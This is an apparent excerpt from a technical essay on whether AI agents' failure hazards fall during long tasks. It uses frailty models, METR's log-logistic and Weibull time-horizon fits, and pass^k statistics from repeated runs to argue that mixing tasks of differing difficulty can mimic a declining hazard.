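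Vaupel and Yashin also describe crossovers, in which a disadvantaged population has the lower death rate at advanced ages. The two-group pool of tasks can produce one if a second agent matches the first on easy tasks but has r = 0.8 instead of 0.9 on hard ones. The second agent's pooled hazard is 10.5% at the first step, against 5.5% for the first agent, but by step 21 it is 1.3%, against 2.2%. The weaker agent looks more dependable at that point only because it has already failed on nearly all the hard tasks. Its success rate at twenty steps is still lower, 0.41 compared with 0.47, and it stays lower at every length. Success rates are therefore a safer way to compare agents than hazards late in a task.

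### Gamma frailty and the power-law tail

Two groups make the arithmetic easy, but difficulty in a real pool probably varies more smoothly. The usual model for a smooth spread is the gamma distribution, which is defined over positive numbers and has a shape a and a scale θ. If each task has a constant hazard and the hazards across the pool follow this distribution, their mean is aθ and their variance is aθ². When a is small, many tasks carry almost no risk and a few are very risky.

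The density of the hazards is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−λ/θ). Selection up to length t multiplies this by e^(−λt), which gives λ^(a−1) e^(−λ(1/θ + t)). That is another gamma density with the same shape a and a smaller scale, θ/(1 + θt). The total area under the density, which is the share of runs that survive, shrinks by the ratio of the two scales raised to the power a:

$$S(t) = (1 + \theta t)^{-a}$$

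The pooled hazard is the mean of the new distribution, aθ/(1 + θt).

For lengths much greater than 1/θ, the curve is close to (θt)^(−a), a power law. Doubling the length of a task then multiplies success by 2^(−a), however long the task already is. In the uniform-step model doubling the length squares the success rate, which costs more and more as tasks lengthen. With a = 1 and θ = 0.05 per minute, for instance, success is 1/2 at 20 minutes, 1/4 at 60 and 1/8 at 140, so the successive halvings take 20, 40 and 80 minutes. An exponential curve with the same success rate at 20 minutes would be down to 0.8% at 140. (The same algebra can produce power laws in repeated attempts at mathematics problems.)

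Gamma frailty is popular partly because it is convenient, and Vaupel and Missov list its simple algebra among the reasons for using it. They also give the better reason that, for a broad class of frailty distributions, the survivors' frailties approach a gamma distribution as fewer remain, even if the original population looked quite different.

That class does not include the two-group pool, because its survivors end up with nearly the same hazard. At ten steps, a gamma pool with the same mean and variance of hazards has a success rate of 0.615, close to the two-group pool's 0.627. At a thousand steps, the gamma pool succeeds 0.44% of the time and the two-group pool 0.002%, a factor of about two hundred. Success rates on short tasks are therefore a poor guide to success rates on very long ones, even if we know that the pool is a mixture and how widely its hazards vary.

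The lowest hazards in the pool determine what happens there. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works this out for a different question, why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer. For example, a book in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one in print for three. Ord shows that this pattern, often taken to mean that each item's hazard declines, also arises when each item has a constant hazard but the hazards differ, or when a single item's constant hazard is unknown. In the second case, every year of survival is evidence that the hazard is low, although the item is no sturdier than before.

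In Ord's main example, hazards spread evenly between zero and a maximum K. The average curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt}$$

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, leaving 1/(Kt), a power law with exponent 1. The pooled hazard approaches 1/t, whatever K is. A gamma pool with a = 1 has the same exponent because its density is also flat near zero. If every hazard exceeds some minimum, however small, the curve eventually decays exponentially instead of as a power law. A tool that crashes once in every thousand steps, regardless of the task, would set such a minimum.

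Ord traces the idea to a calculation by Pierre-Simon Laplace about drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones. Laplace assumed that every share was equally likely and put each ball back after drawing it. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). In the equivalent pool of tasks, r takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Average success over n steps is 1/(n + 1), or about 1% at a hundred steps. If every task instead had the average step success rate of 0.5, the chance of success over a hundred steps would be less than one in 10³⁰.

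### Which curves a mixture can produce

If each task in a pool has a constant hazard, the pool's success curve starts at 100% and is completely monotone, which means its derivatives alternate in sign forever. The curve always falls, the rate at which it falls always shrinks, that shrinking slows down, and so on. Every curve that fits this description could have come from such a pool, but some curves with long tails don't fit it.

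A mixture of exponentials must be completely monotone because each differentiation of e^(−λt) multiplies it by −λ, which flips the sign, and an average of curves whose derivatives share a sign has a derivative with that sign too. Sergei Bernstein proved the converse, that every completely monotone curve starting at 100% is a mixture of exponentials.

*An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) applies a closely related condition to the falling death rate of early childhood. In its model, each child has some number of lasting vulnerabilities, each of which adds a constant amount to the child's hazard. The death rate among survivors falls because the children with the most vulnerabilities tend to die first. Mechanisms of this kind, whose rates are constant but may differ from one another, can produce a declining childhood hazard if and only if the hazard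 is completely monotone.

The condition rules out any curve whose hazard rises, including the previous section's curve, where steps become harder after step 20. It also rules out some curves whose hazard falls. For example, a hazard of 5% per step until step 20 and 1% from then on could not come from mixing constant hazards, because mixing always lowers the pooled hazard smoothly. A pooled Weibull curve meets the condition if its shape κ is at most 1. A log-logistic curve meets it if its slope β is at most 1, and with β = 1 it is identical to the gamma mixture with a = 1. If β is above 1, the log-logistic curve fails the condition because its hazard rises from zero before it falls.

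Complete monotonicity is a weak test on real data. A few hundred runs can show whether a curve falls and perhaps whether it flattens, but they can't establish the sign of its fifth derivative.

### Other causes of a falling hazard

Mixing can explain a falling hazard, but any curve that a pool of unlike tasks produces could also come from identical tasks whose hazard declines as the agent works through them. Even an exact measurement of the pooled curve could not distinguish the two cases. To match the curve from gamma-distributed hazards, each identical task would need a hazard of aθ/(1 + θt). Ord also distinguishes winnowing, in which fragile items disappear, from a process that strengthens each item. Proschan was similarly cautious, writing only that falling failure rates in other fields "may well be" the result of mixing.

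A pool in which 30% of tasks carry no risk and 70% have r = 0.95 has exactly the same success curve as the earlier tasks with at most one hard decision, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ. The success rates of individual tasks differ, however. At fifty steps, 8% of the tasks with at most one hard decision always succeed and the other 92% succeed 30% of the time, while in the pool 30% always succeed and the other 70% succeed 8% of the time. Running each task repeatedly would therefore distinguish the two cases.

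A pooled hazard can fall even when every individual hazard is rising, as Gurland and Sethuraman warn in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*. Suppose that hazards start at 0.01 per minute for half the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, and that every hazard then climbs by 0.0005 each minute. The variance of the hazards across tasks starts at 0.002, which outweighs the climb, so the pooled hazard falls from 5.5% to 3.1% per minute over the first 29 minutes before it starts to rise. A study whose longest task took half an hour would show a steady improvement even though every task's hazard was rising. Ord finds that the power-law tail survives even if each hazard grows as a fixed power of time, but not if it grows exponentially.

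*Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a University of Surrey physics blog post, applies Proschan's result to crystals forming in small droplets. It recommends plotting the pooled times against an exponential and treating an upward bend as the sign that the droplets differ. This popular shortcut is sound only if each droplet has a constant rate of crystal formation, which the pooled plot can't confirm. Proschan could rely on it because he had looked at each aircraft separately.

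Ten-step and fifty-step tasks are different tasks, so the pooled curve reflects pure selection only if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If hard tasks made up half the pool at ten steps but 90% of it at fifty, success at fifty steps would be 0.065. That is close to the 0.059 that the average rate of 0.945 predicts, so the tasks could appear equally difficult when they are not. If longer tasks were instead easier per step, the hazard inferred from the curve would fall even if all tasks of the same length were equally difficult.

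According to Vaupel and Yashin, one useful clue that a population is mixed is a conflict between its pooled curve and independent knowledge of individuals. If biology indicates that each person's hazard rises exponentially, but the population's hazard levels off, differences between people are a plausible explanation. Vaupel and Yashin add that more research is needed on how to tell when a population is mixed enough for selection to matter. Independent knowledge of individuals is scarce for AI agents. Ord (2026) now accepts, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that their hazards appear to fall with task length.

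## METR's success-versus-length curves

Most of METR's success curves fall more gently than an exponential curve. As with any pooled curve, this could mean either that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on or that the tasks differ in difficulty.

### How METR builds a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Most of the others take from one minute to 30 hours and involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The remaining seven are research problems rated at eight hours each. For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and used the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the human time. Researchers estimated the times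 for the rest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of these have measured human times.

METR scores each of an agent's attempts as a success or a failure and fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

$$\text{success on a task of } t \text{ minutes} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and a larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate q as h(1/q − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A task from a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which stops large families from dominating the result. The fit uses only each run's final outcome, so it contains no information about when a failed run went wrong.

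The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to analyze exams. Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from people's answers to it, while METR uses the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task. This makes the horizon easy to interpret but leaves out all other differences between tasks.

Kwa and colleagues state that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. They also scored the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Each additional feature lowered success by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

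Because h and β determine the whole curve, results at one end affect the fit at the other. METR notes that an agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can get a shorter 80% horizon. Failures on very short tasks matter even more, because the log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result had become worse.

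Until March 2026, a penalty term in METR's fit also made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### One half-life per agent

In 2025, Ord reanalyzed METR's curves and argued that agents have a half-life. He drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's log-logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He considered the exponential more likely before looking at the data because it has one free parameter and the log-logistic has two. He did not test the fit formally and called for someone to do so.

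Ord made one numerical check, using METR's estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25. Under a constant hazard it would be 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a favourable example. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally one sixth to one quarter as long as 50% horizons, and one sixth is only about half the ratio expected under a constant hazard. Part of that gap came from METR's penalty term, which lowered all the 80% horizons.

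A constant hazard fits the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would make it fall more slowly on long tasks even if each person had a constant hazard.

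### A hazard that falls with length

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data:

$$\text{success on a task of } t \text{ minutes} = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The parameter s sets the scale of the curve, and κ sets its shape. The curve is exponential when κ = 1, and when κ = 0.6 the hazard falls by 24% each time the task length doubles.

Hamilton found that κ for the pooled curve was below 1 for every model and for humans, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but κ did not change much with capability. With κ = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, predicted success at 12 hours is 22%, which agrees with the human result that Ord could not explain with a constant hazard.

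Ord changed his mind in February 2026 and accepted that hazards decline, because in these results κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it extends. He gives the AI value of κ as about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models.

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower κ succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon and less often on shorter ones. Suppose one agent has an exponential curve and the other has κ = 0.6. On tasks eight times as long as the horizon, the first succeeds 0.4% of the time and the second 9%. On tasks an eighth of the horizon, the first succeeds 92% of the time and the second 82%.

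Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work instead of accumulating errors. He thinks the low human κ means that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. He also warns that human time and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

The human value of κ is weak evidence for this interpretation. Kwa and colleagues consider the measured human horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low, partly because the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early to start another task. Some people also failed because they lacked the expertise for a task. These failures can happen as easily on short tasks as on long ones. They flatten the success curve and lower κ even if people are no better at correcting their mistakes.

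The κ values for individual AI models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low κ, like humans. But its fitted κ was similar to that of other models. He found this puzzling and thought it might be due to the small amount of data.

The data also do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's log-logistic one. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the two again performed about equally well. The most accurate predictions came from a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in β between models is noise.

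The choice of curve has little effect on METR's main finding that horizons have grown exponentially over time. A METR employee said this in a personal comment on *How to game the METR plot*, adding that the log-logistic is one of many curves that fit reasonably well.

### The same curve from a mixture of tasks

Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that mixing tasks with different constant hazards would make the hazard appear to decline, but his 2026 post doesn't return to this point. Such a mixture would produce a pooled κ below 1, so a value below 1 can't show that the hazard falls within any task.

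Zhao (2026), in the single-author preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how little we can learn from the pooled curve. Zhao discloses that AI assistants derived much of the mathematics, but the two results that matter here are easier to trust because they follow quickly from established theorems.

METR's formula can describe a mixture of constant hazards only if β is at most 1. Published horizons can be used to check this, because the 80% horizon is (1/4)^(1/β) times the 50% horizon. So β is at most 1 if and only if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

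Kwa and colleagues reported that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between 0.77 and 1. By this check, the mixture explanation could account for the curves of most of those models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes give β = 1.01, so close to the boundary that rounding could put it on either side.

Whether β is above 1 can also depend on which task suite is used. When Zhao refitted METR's curves, 15 of 32 models had β above 1 on the original tasks, but only 1 of 20 did on the enlarged suite. GPT-5's β fell from 1.11 to 0.79. Zhao gives no margins of error for these slopes.

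The condition holds for an exact log-logistic curve, so a fitted β slightly above 1 is only weak evidence against such a mixture. Suppose every task had the same constant hazard λ. On the scale that METR uses for its regression, the steepness of the resulting exponential curve is

$$\frac{\lambda t}{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}$$

This is greater than 1 at every length and equals 1.39 at the half-life, so a log-logistic curve fitted to such data would have β above 1 even though no task's hazard rises. GPT-5's original β of 1.11 is compatible with constant hazards that differ only modestly between tasks.

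### Falling, constant and rising hazards

Zhao's second result allows the hazard to change within each task. Each task has a frailty Z, and its success rate at length t is

$$e^{-Z (t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

In this formula, κ describes individual tasks and has the same value for each, while Z differs between tasks. Zhao shows that such a pool of tasks can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if κ is at least β.

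The easiest case to verify is κ = β. Set s equal to h and let the frailties follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average success rate is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-z(t/h)^{\beta}}\, e^{-z}\, dz = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

which is METR's curve. Higher values of κ give the same curve if the frailties are spread more widely. For a pooled slope of β = 0.8, Zhao gives examples with single-task values of 0.8, 1 and 2. The hazard within each task falls in the first case, stays constant in the second and rises in the third, but the pooled curves are identical at every length.

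The single-task κ can't be smaller than β. As task length t approaches zero, a single task's failure rate shrinks in proportion to t^κ, while the log-logistic curve's failure rate shrinks in proportion to t^β. Averaging over tasks can slow this decline if a few tasks have extremely high frailties, but it can't speed it up.

The same applies to Hamilton's Weibull curves. A pooled κ of 0.6 is compatible with any single-task κ of 0.6 or more, including values above 1. Zhao illustrates this by simulating agents with a constant hazard within each task. Fitting a Weibull curve to their pooled results gives κ = 0.53, which is below Hamilton's range for leading models.

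Tasks would have to differ greatly in difficulty for mixing to explain the whole effect. If β = 1 and each task has a constant hazard, a task at the 90th percentile of difficulty is about 22 times as risky per minute as one at the 10th percentile. Errors in the recorded human times could account for much of this spread. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' time estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Two tasks of the same true length could therefore have recorded lengths that differ by a factor of 16, as would their hazards per recorded minute. Variation in messiness would add real differences in difficulty.

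METR also estimated how the results would change without errors in the human times, by adding more noise to those times and extrapolating backwards. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 80% horizon went from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to a sixth, which corresponds to β rising from 0.6 to 0.77. On this estimate, timing errors explain part of the shallow slope, but β is still below 1 without them. METR stresses that the extrapolation is very uncertain.

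### Two assumptions about task length

Zhao's result on single-task hazards assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, so two-hour tasks must have the same mix of high and low frailties as two-minute tasks. There are several reasons to doubt that METR's tasks do. Kwa and colleagues found that messiness increases with task length and that very few short tasks are messy. Success rates also drop abruptly between the single actions, which all take less than a minute, and the longer tasks.

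Recorded time may not mean the same thing at every task length. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people at work and found that reading instructions and learning how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. This overhead lengthens the task but probably gives an agent few chances to fail.

The longest human times may be too short or too long. Kwa and colleagues thought they might be too short, because the team counted only successful attempts and many people failed the longer tasks. METR now suspects that most of them are too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

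The pooled curve is steeper if longer tasks are harder per recorded minute, and shallower if they are easier. In the first case, the single-task κ could be below β, so the hazard within each task might fall more than the pooled curve suggests.

The other assumption is that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, so the risk of failing in the first hour of an eight-hour task equals the risk of failing a one-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this because no task appears in it at two lengths.

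METR's tasks do not fit the assumption well. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a financial program by writing code for a graphics processor. Nothing suggests that the first nine minutes of speeding up the program resemble fixing the bug. METR also designs its tasks as coherent units that people can't easily divide, and it would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

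Hamilton and Ord need this assumption as much as Zhao does when they describe hazards that decline as a task goes on. Without it, the curves show only how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones. Repeated runs of the same task can narrow the possible values of κ, but they don't remove the need for the assumption, because every run has the same length.

### Horizons at 80%, 90% and 99%

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table gives each horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon, and the last column shows the 99% horizon of an agent whose 50% horizon is two hours.

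| Pooled curve | 80% | 90% | 99% | Longest task at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1/69 | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1/110 | 65 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 1/1,160 | 6 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1/99 | 73 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1/251 | 29 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1/2,120 | 3 seconds |

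The log-logistic curve with β = 0.83 and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 are equally steep at 50% success. Their 80% horizons are close enough to be hard to tell apart using METR's data, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 4.6.

Ord reports a larger gap for the fitted curves, with a Weibull 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. Two curves fitted to the same scattered results can differ in steepness at 50%, so the size of the gap depends on the fitted parameters. If both curves have the same 50% horizon and κ is 0.6, a 20-fold gap requires β to be about 1.13. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

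Uncertainty about the parameters can matter as much as the type of curve. Lowering κ from 0.9 to 0.6, the two ends of Hamilton's range for leading models, makes the 99% horizon about ten times shorter.

These differences also affect forecasts. In 2025, when METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With κ = 0.6, the delay would be about six years. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, which shortens the delays to 2.2 years for the exponential curve and 3.7 years for the Weibull. These figures assume that κ stays the same as models improve, which is consistent with Hamilton's results so far.

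All the curves in the table approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. Hamilton doubts this is realistic, since even the best systems have some background rate of random errors. METR tried a log-logistic curve capped at 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With β = 1, this cap cuts the 99% horizon roughly in half.

Choosing between these possibilities would take far more data. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% that attempted each task once would have a 5% chance of completing all 300. METR's current suite has 228 tasks in total, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours.

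## Running the same task more than once

Two agents attempt the same 100 two-hour tasks, and each succeeds on half of them. The first always solves the same 50 tasks, while the second has a 50% chance on every task. Their success curves both pass through 50% at two hours. After both agents run every task again, the first has solved 50 tasks both times, and the second only about 25.

Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The first agent has a pass^2 of 0.5 and the second has 0.25. With five attempts, the first agent's pass^5 is still 0.5, while the second's drops to 0.03.

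The first agent's 50% success rate is pooled across its tasks, and no single task has that rate. Someone who wants to delegate one of these tasks could find out from a single trial run whether the agent can do it. With the second agent, a successful trial run would not help predict the result of the next attempt.

Let p be the success rate on one task, and let E and Var be the average and variance over tasks. If the runs of a task are independent, both of two runs succeed with probability p², so

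$$\text{pass}^2 = E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Pass^2 exceeds the square of the pooled success rate by the variance of the per-task success rates. This variance is 0.25 for the first agent, the largest possible at a pooled rate of 50%, and zero for the second.

The same comparison works for more than two runs. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) use Jensen's inequality to prove that pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is at least the k-th power of the single-run success rate. The two are equal only if every run has the same chance of success. In one of their examples, a company's refund agent has a measured success rate of 72%. If all refund requests are equally hard, pass^5 is 0.72⁵, or 19%. If the agent always succeeds on some requests and always fails on the rest, pass^5 is 72%.

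Tran-Truong and Le recommend checking for this gap before treating repeated runs as independent trials with one success rate. The gap doesn't identify its cause, because runs can agree when tasks differ in difficulty or when the runs share something temporary, such as cached data. Tran-Truong and Le test their formulas on simulated runs and leave real agent benchmarks to future work.

### Eight successes in a row

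*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure the reliability of customer-service agents. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent answers questions and changes orders or bookings. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required. Each run of a task starts from the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer, but the customer's wording varies.

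To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average this share over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed rate of 75% would give 56%. The squared figure is too high on average, because squaring a noisy estimate adds the variance of the noise to the result.

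GPT-4o, the best agent Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded on 61.2% of single runs of the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, was below 25%. They correctly conclude that the agent is inconsistent, since an agent that always solved the same tasks would have had a pass^8 of about 61%. But if all tasks were equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. The actual result is well away from both figures, so the tasks differ a great deal in difficulty and the agent is also unreliable on many of them.

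Those two figures don't determine the distribution of per-task success rates. The agent might solve a quarter of the tasks every time and succeed 48% of the time on the others. Or it might succeed 94% of the time on two fifths of the tasks and 39% of the time on the rest, with no task certain to be solved. Both cases give a single-run rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about a quarter.

Finding the distribution of success rates across tasks takes many runs of each task. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each of the 115 shop tasks and found a wide range of success rates. They used the results to look for faulty tasks, starting with those the agent never solved. They separately checked 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four of the failures to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. If a fault makes a task impossible, every run fails, which increases the measured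 differences between tasks for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

### How often METR's runs agree

When an AI model attempts the same METR task more than once, its runs usually all succeed or all fail. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyze runs by 26 models on METR's newer suite and find that this happened for 83% of model-task pairs. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

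The 60% figure for independent runs also assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard for a given model. It comes from a version of METR's log-logistic fit in which a model's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a human. The figure is already high because many tasks are much too short or much too long for a given model to produce mixed results. With a 99% chance of success, eight runs all succeed or all fail 92% of the time, and with a 50% chance, less than 1% of the time. Runs that don't influence each other would also produce the additional agreement in the data if tasks of the same length had different success rates.

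Getting the same result on every run also doesn't prove that a model will always or never solve a task. A model with a 90% success rate succeeds on eight runs in a row 43% of the time. Eight successes in eight runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any success rate above 69%.

Nguyen and Fithian try to account for the agreement by giving each task its own difficulty, which is the same for all models. They also allow further correlation between a model's runs on the same task, since a single difficulty score can't fully capture how well a particular model suits a particular task. Correlated runs provide less information about the pooled success rate than independent ones. If any two runs of a task have a correlation of 0.5, eight runs provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent runs. In that case, running more tasks improves a horizon estimate far more than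 repeating the same ones.

Agents appear less consistent on other benchmarks. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of agent reliability tests, agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, and this holds for every model tested. They tend to take similar kinds of actions on each run, but in a different order. The contrast with METR may come partly from the choice of tasks, because METR's suite includes tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, and many of them are far from any one model's limit.

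### Two runs and one longer task

Agreement between runs can also provide evidence about the hazard within a task, which a single success curve does not determine. Zhao derives a test from this.

The test is easiest to follow when each task's hazard stays constant throughout. Two runs of a 30-minute task then carry the same total risk as one run of an hour-long task with the same hazard, so the agent is as likely to succeed on both short runs as on the long one. This holds for any hazard, so if difficulty has the same spread at every task length, average pass^2 at 30 minutes equals the average single-run success rate at 60 minutes.

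In Zhao's frailty model, a task with frailty Z and length t has a success rate of e^(−Z(t/s)^κ), where κ describes the single task. For two independent runs, squaring this rate gives

$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^{\kappa}}\right)^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^{\kappa}} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/\kappa}\,t/s\right)^{\kappa}}$$

The last expression is the chance of succeeding once on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/κ) times as long. Averaging over all frailties gives

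$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S\left(2^{1/\kappa}\,t\right)$$

where S is the pooled single-run curve. On an axis where each doubling of task length takes up one unit, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve moved to the left by 1/κ. The distribution of frailties, which is unknown, has dropped out of the comparison.

For METR's log-logistic curve, pass^2 at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(β/κ)). With β = 0.8, the single-task values of 0.8, 1 and 2 that share one single-run curve lead to different results when the agent has to succeed twice:

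| Single-task κ | Hazard within a task | Shift in doublings | pass^2 at the 50% horizon | Length at which pass^2 is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 of the horizon |
| 1 | Constant | 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 of the horizon |
| 2 | Rises | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.71 of the horizon |

Closer agreement between runs of the same task points to a rising hazard. A high κ makes each task's own success curve steep. Steep curves can pool into a gently sloping one only if the tasks differ widely in difficulty, and such differences make runs of the same task agree.

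The effect is small compared with the noise in a typical study. Even if a researcher ran each of 100 tasks at the 50% horizon often enough to know its success rate exactly, the choice of tasks alone would give pass^2 a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points when κ = 1. That is as large as the difference in pass^2 between a constant hazard and κ = 0.8. Zhao gains some precision by using tasks of all lengths together.

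The test doesn't depend on the Weibull form of the hazard. If a task's average hazard from the start up to a given length never rises with that length, reaching twice the total risk takes at least twice the length, so the shift is at least one doubling. A shift of less than one doubling is therefore evidence against a constant or steadily falling hazard. It doesn't prove that the hazard rises everywhere, because the shift can be below one doubling at some lengths and above one at others.

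The same formula applies to longer series of successes. Zhao reports that Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026), in the preprint *The reliability gap*, fitted curves to METR's runs for pass^4, the chance of succeeding in all of four runs. On average over models, the 50% horizon for pass^4 was shorter than the single-run horizon by a factor of 2.33 in METR's older data and 2.39 in the newer data. An agent with a two-hour single-run horizon would have an even chance of four straight successes on tasks of about 51 minutes.

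If the hazard were constant within each task, the ratio would be 4 and the agent's tasks could last only 30 minutes, whether or not the tasks were equally hard. In Zhao's model the ratio is 4^(1/κ), so the two averages correspond to a κ of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría treats the ratio as a measure of unreliability and does not use it to study the hazard.

### Results of the shift test

Zhao applied the test to both public releases of METR's runs, using 33 models from the older release and 20 from the newer one. For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to the single-run success rates, then fitted a second curve with the same slope to the pass^2 estimates and calculated how far it had shifted from the first. To obtain 95% intervals, Zhao repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the task families.

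In the main analyses, no interval for the shift lay entirely above one, so repeated runs do not support the decline that Hamilton and Ord inferred from pooled curves.

This is weaker evidence against a falling hazard than it seems. Since κ can't be less than β, the shift can't be more than 1/β. For Claude 4 Opus in the newer release, 1/β is 1.15, so a falling hazard would have to produce a shift between 1 and 1.15. The interval for the model's shift ran from 0.51 to 1.07, which is so wide that it would have included 1 even if the estimate had been 1.15.

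The evidence for a rising hazard comes from the strongest models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The older release has five (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) and the newer one has ten. The table shows how many of the models with enough data have an interval entirely below one.

| Runs and tasks in the analysis | Older release | Newer release |
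|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks of at least 8 minutes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Tasks of at most 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

In the older release, the estimated shifts from different batches range from 0.24 to 0.43, and no interval extends above 0.79. For o3 and GPT-5, the pooled curve already suggested a rising hazard, because their β was above 1. Repeated runs make more difference for the other three models. The two releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Zhao calculates each interval separately, without correcting for the number of models and analyses.

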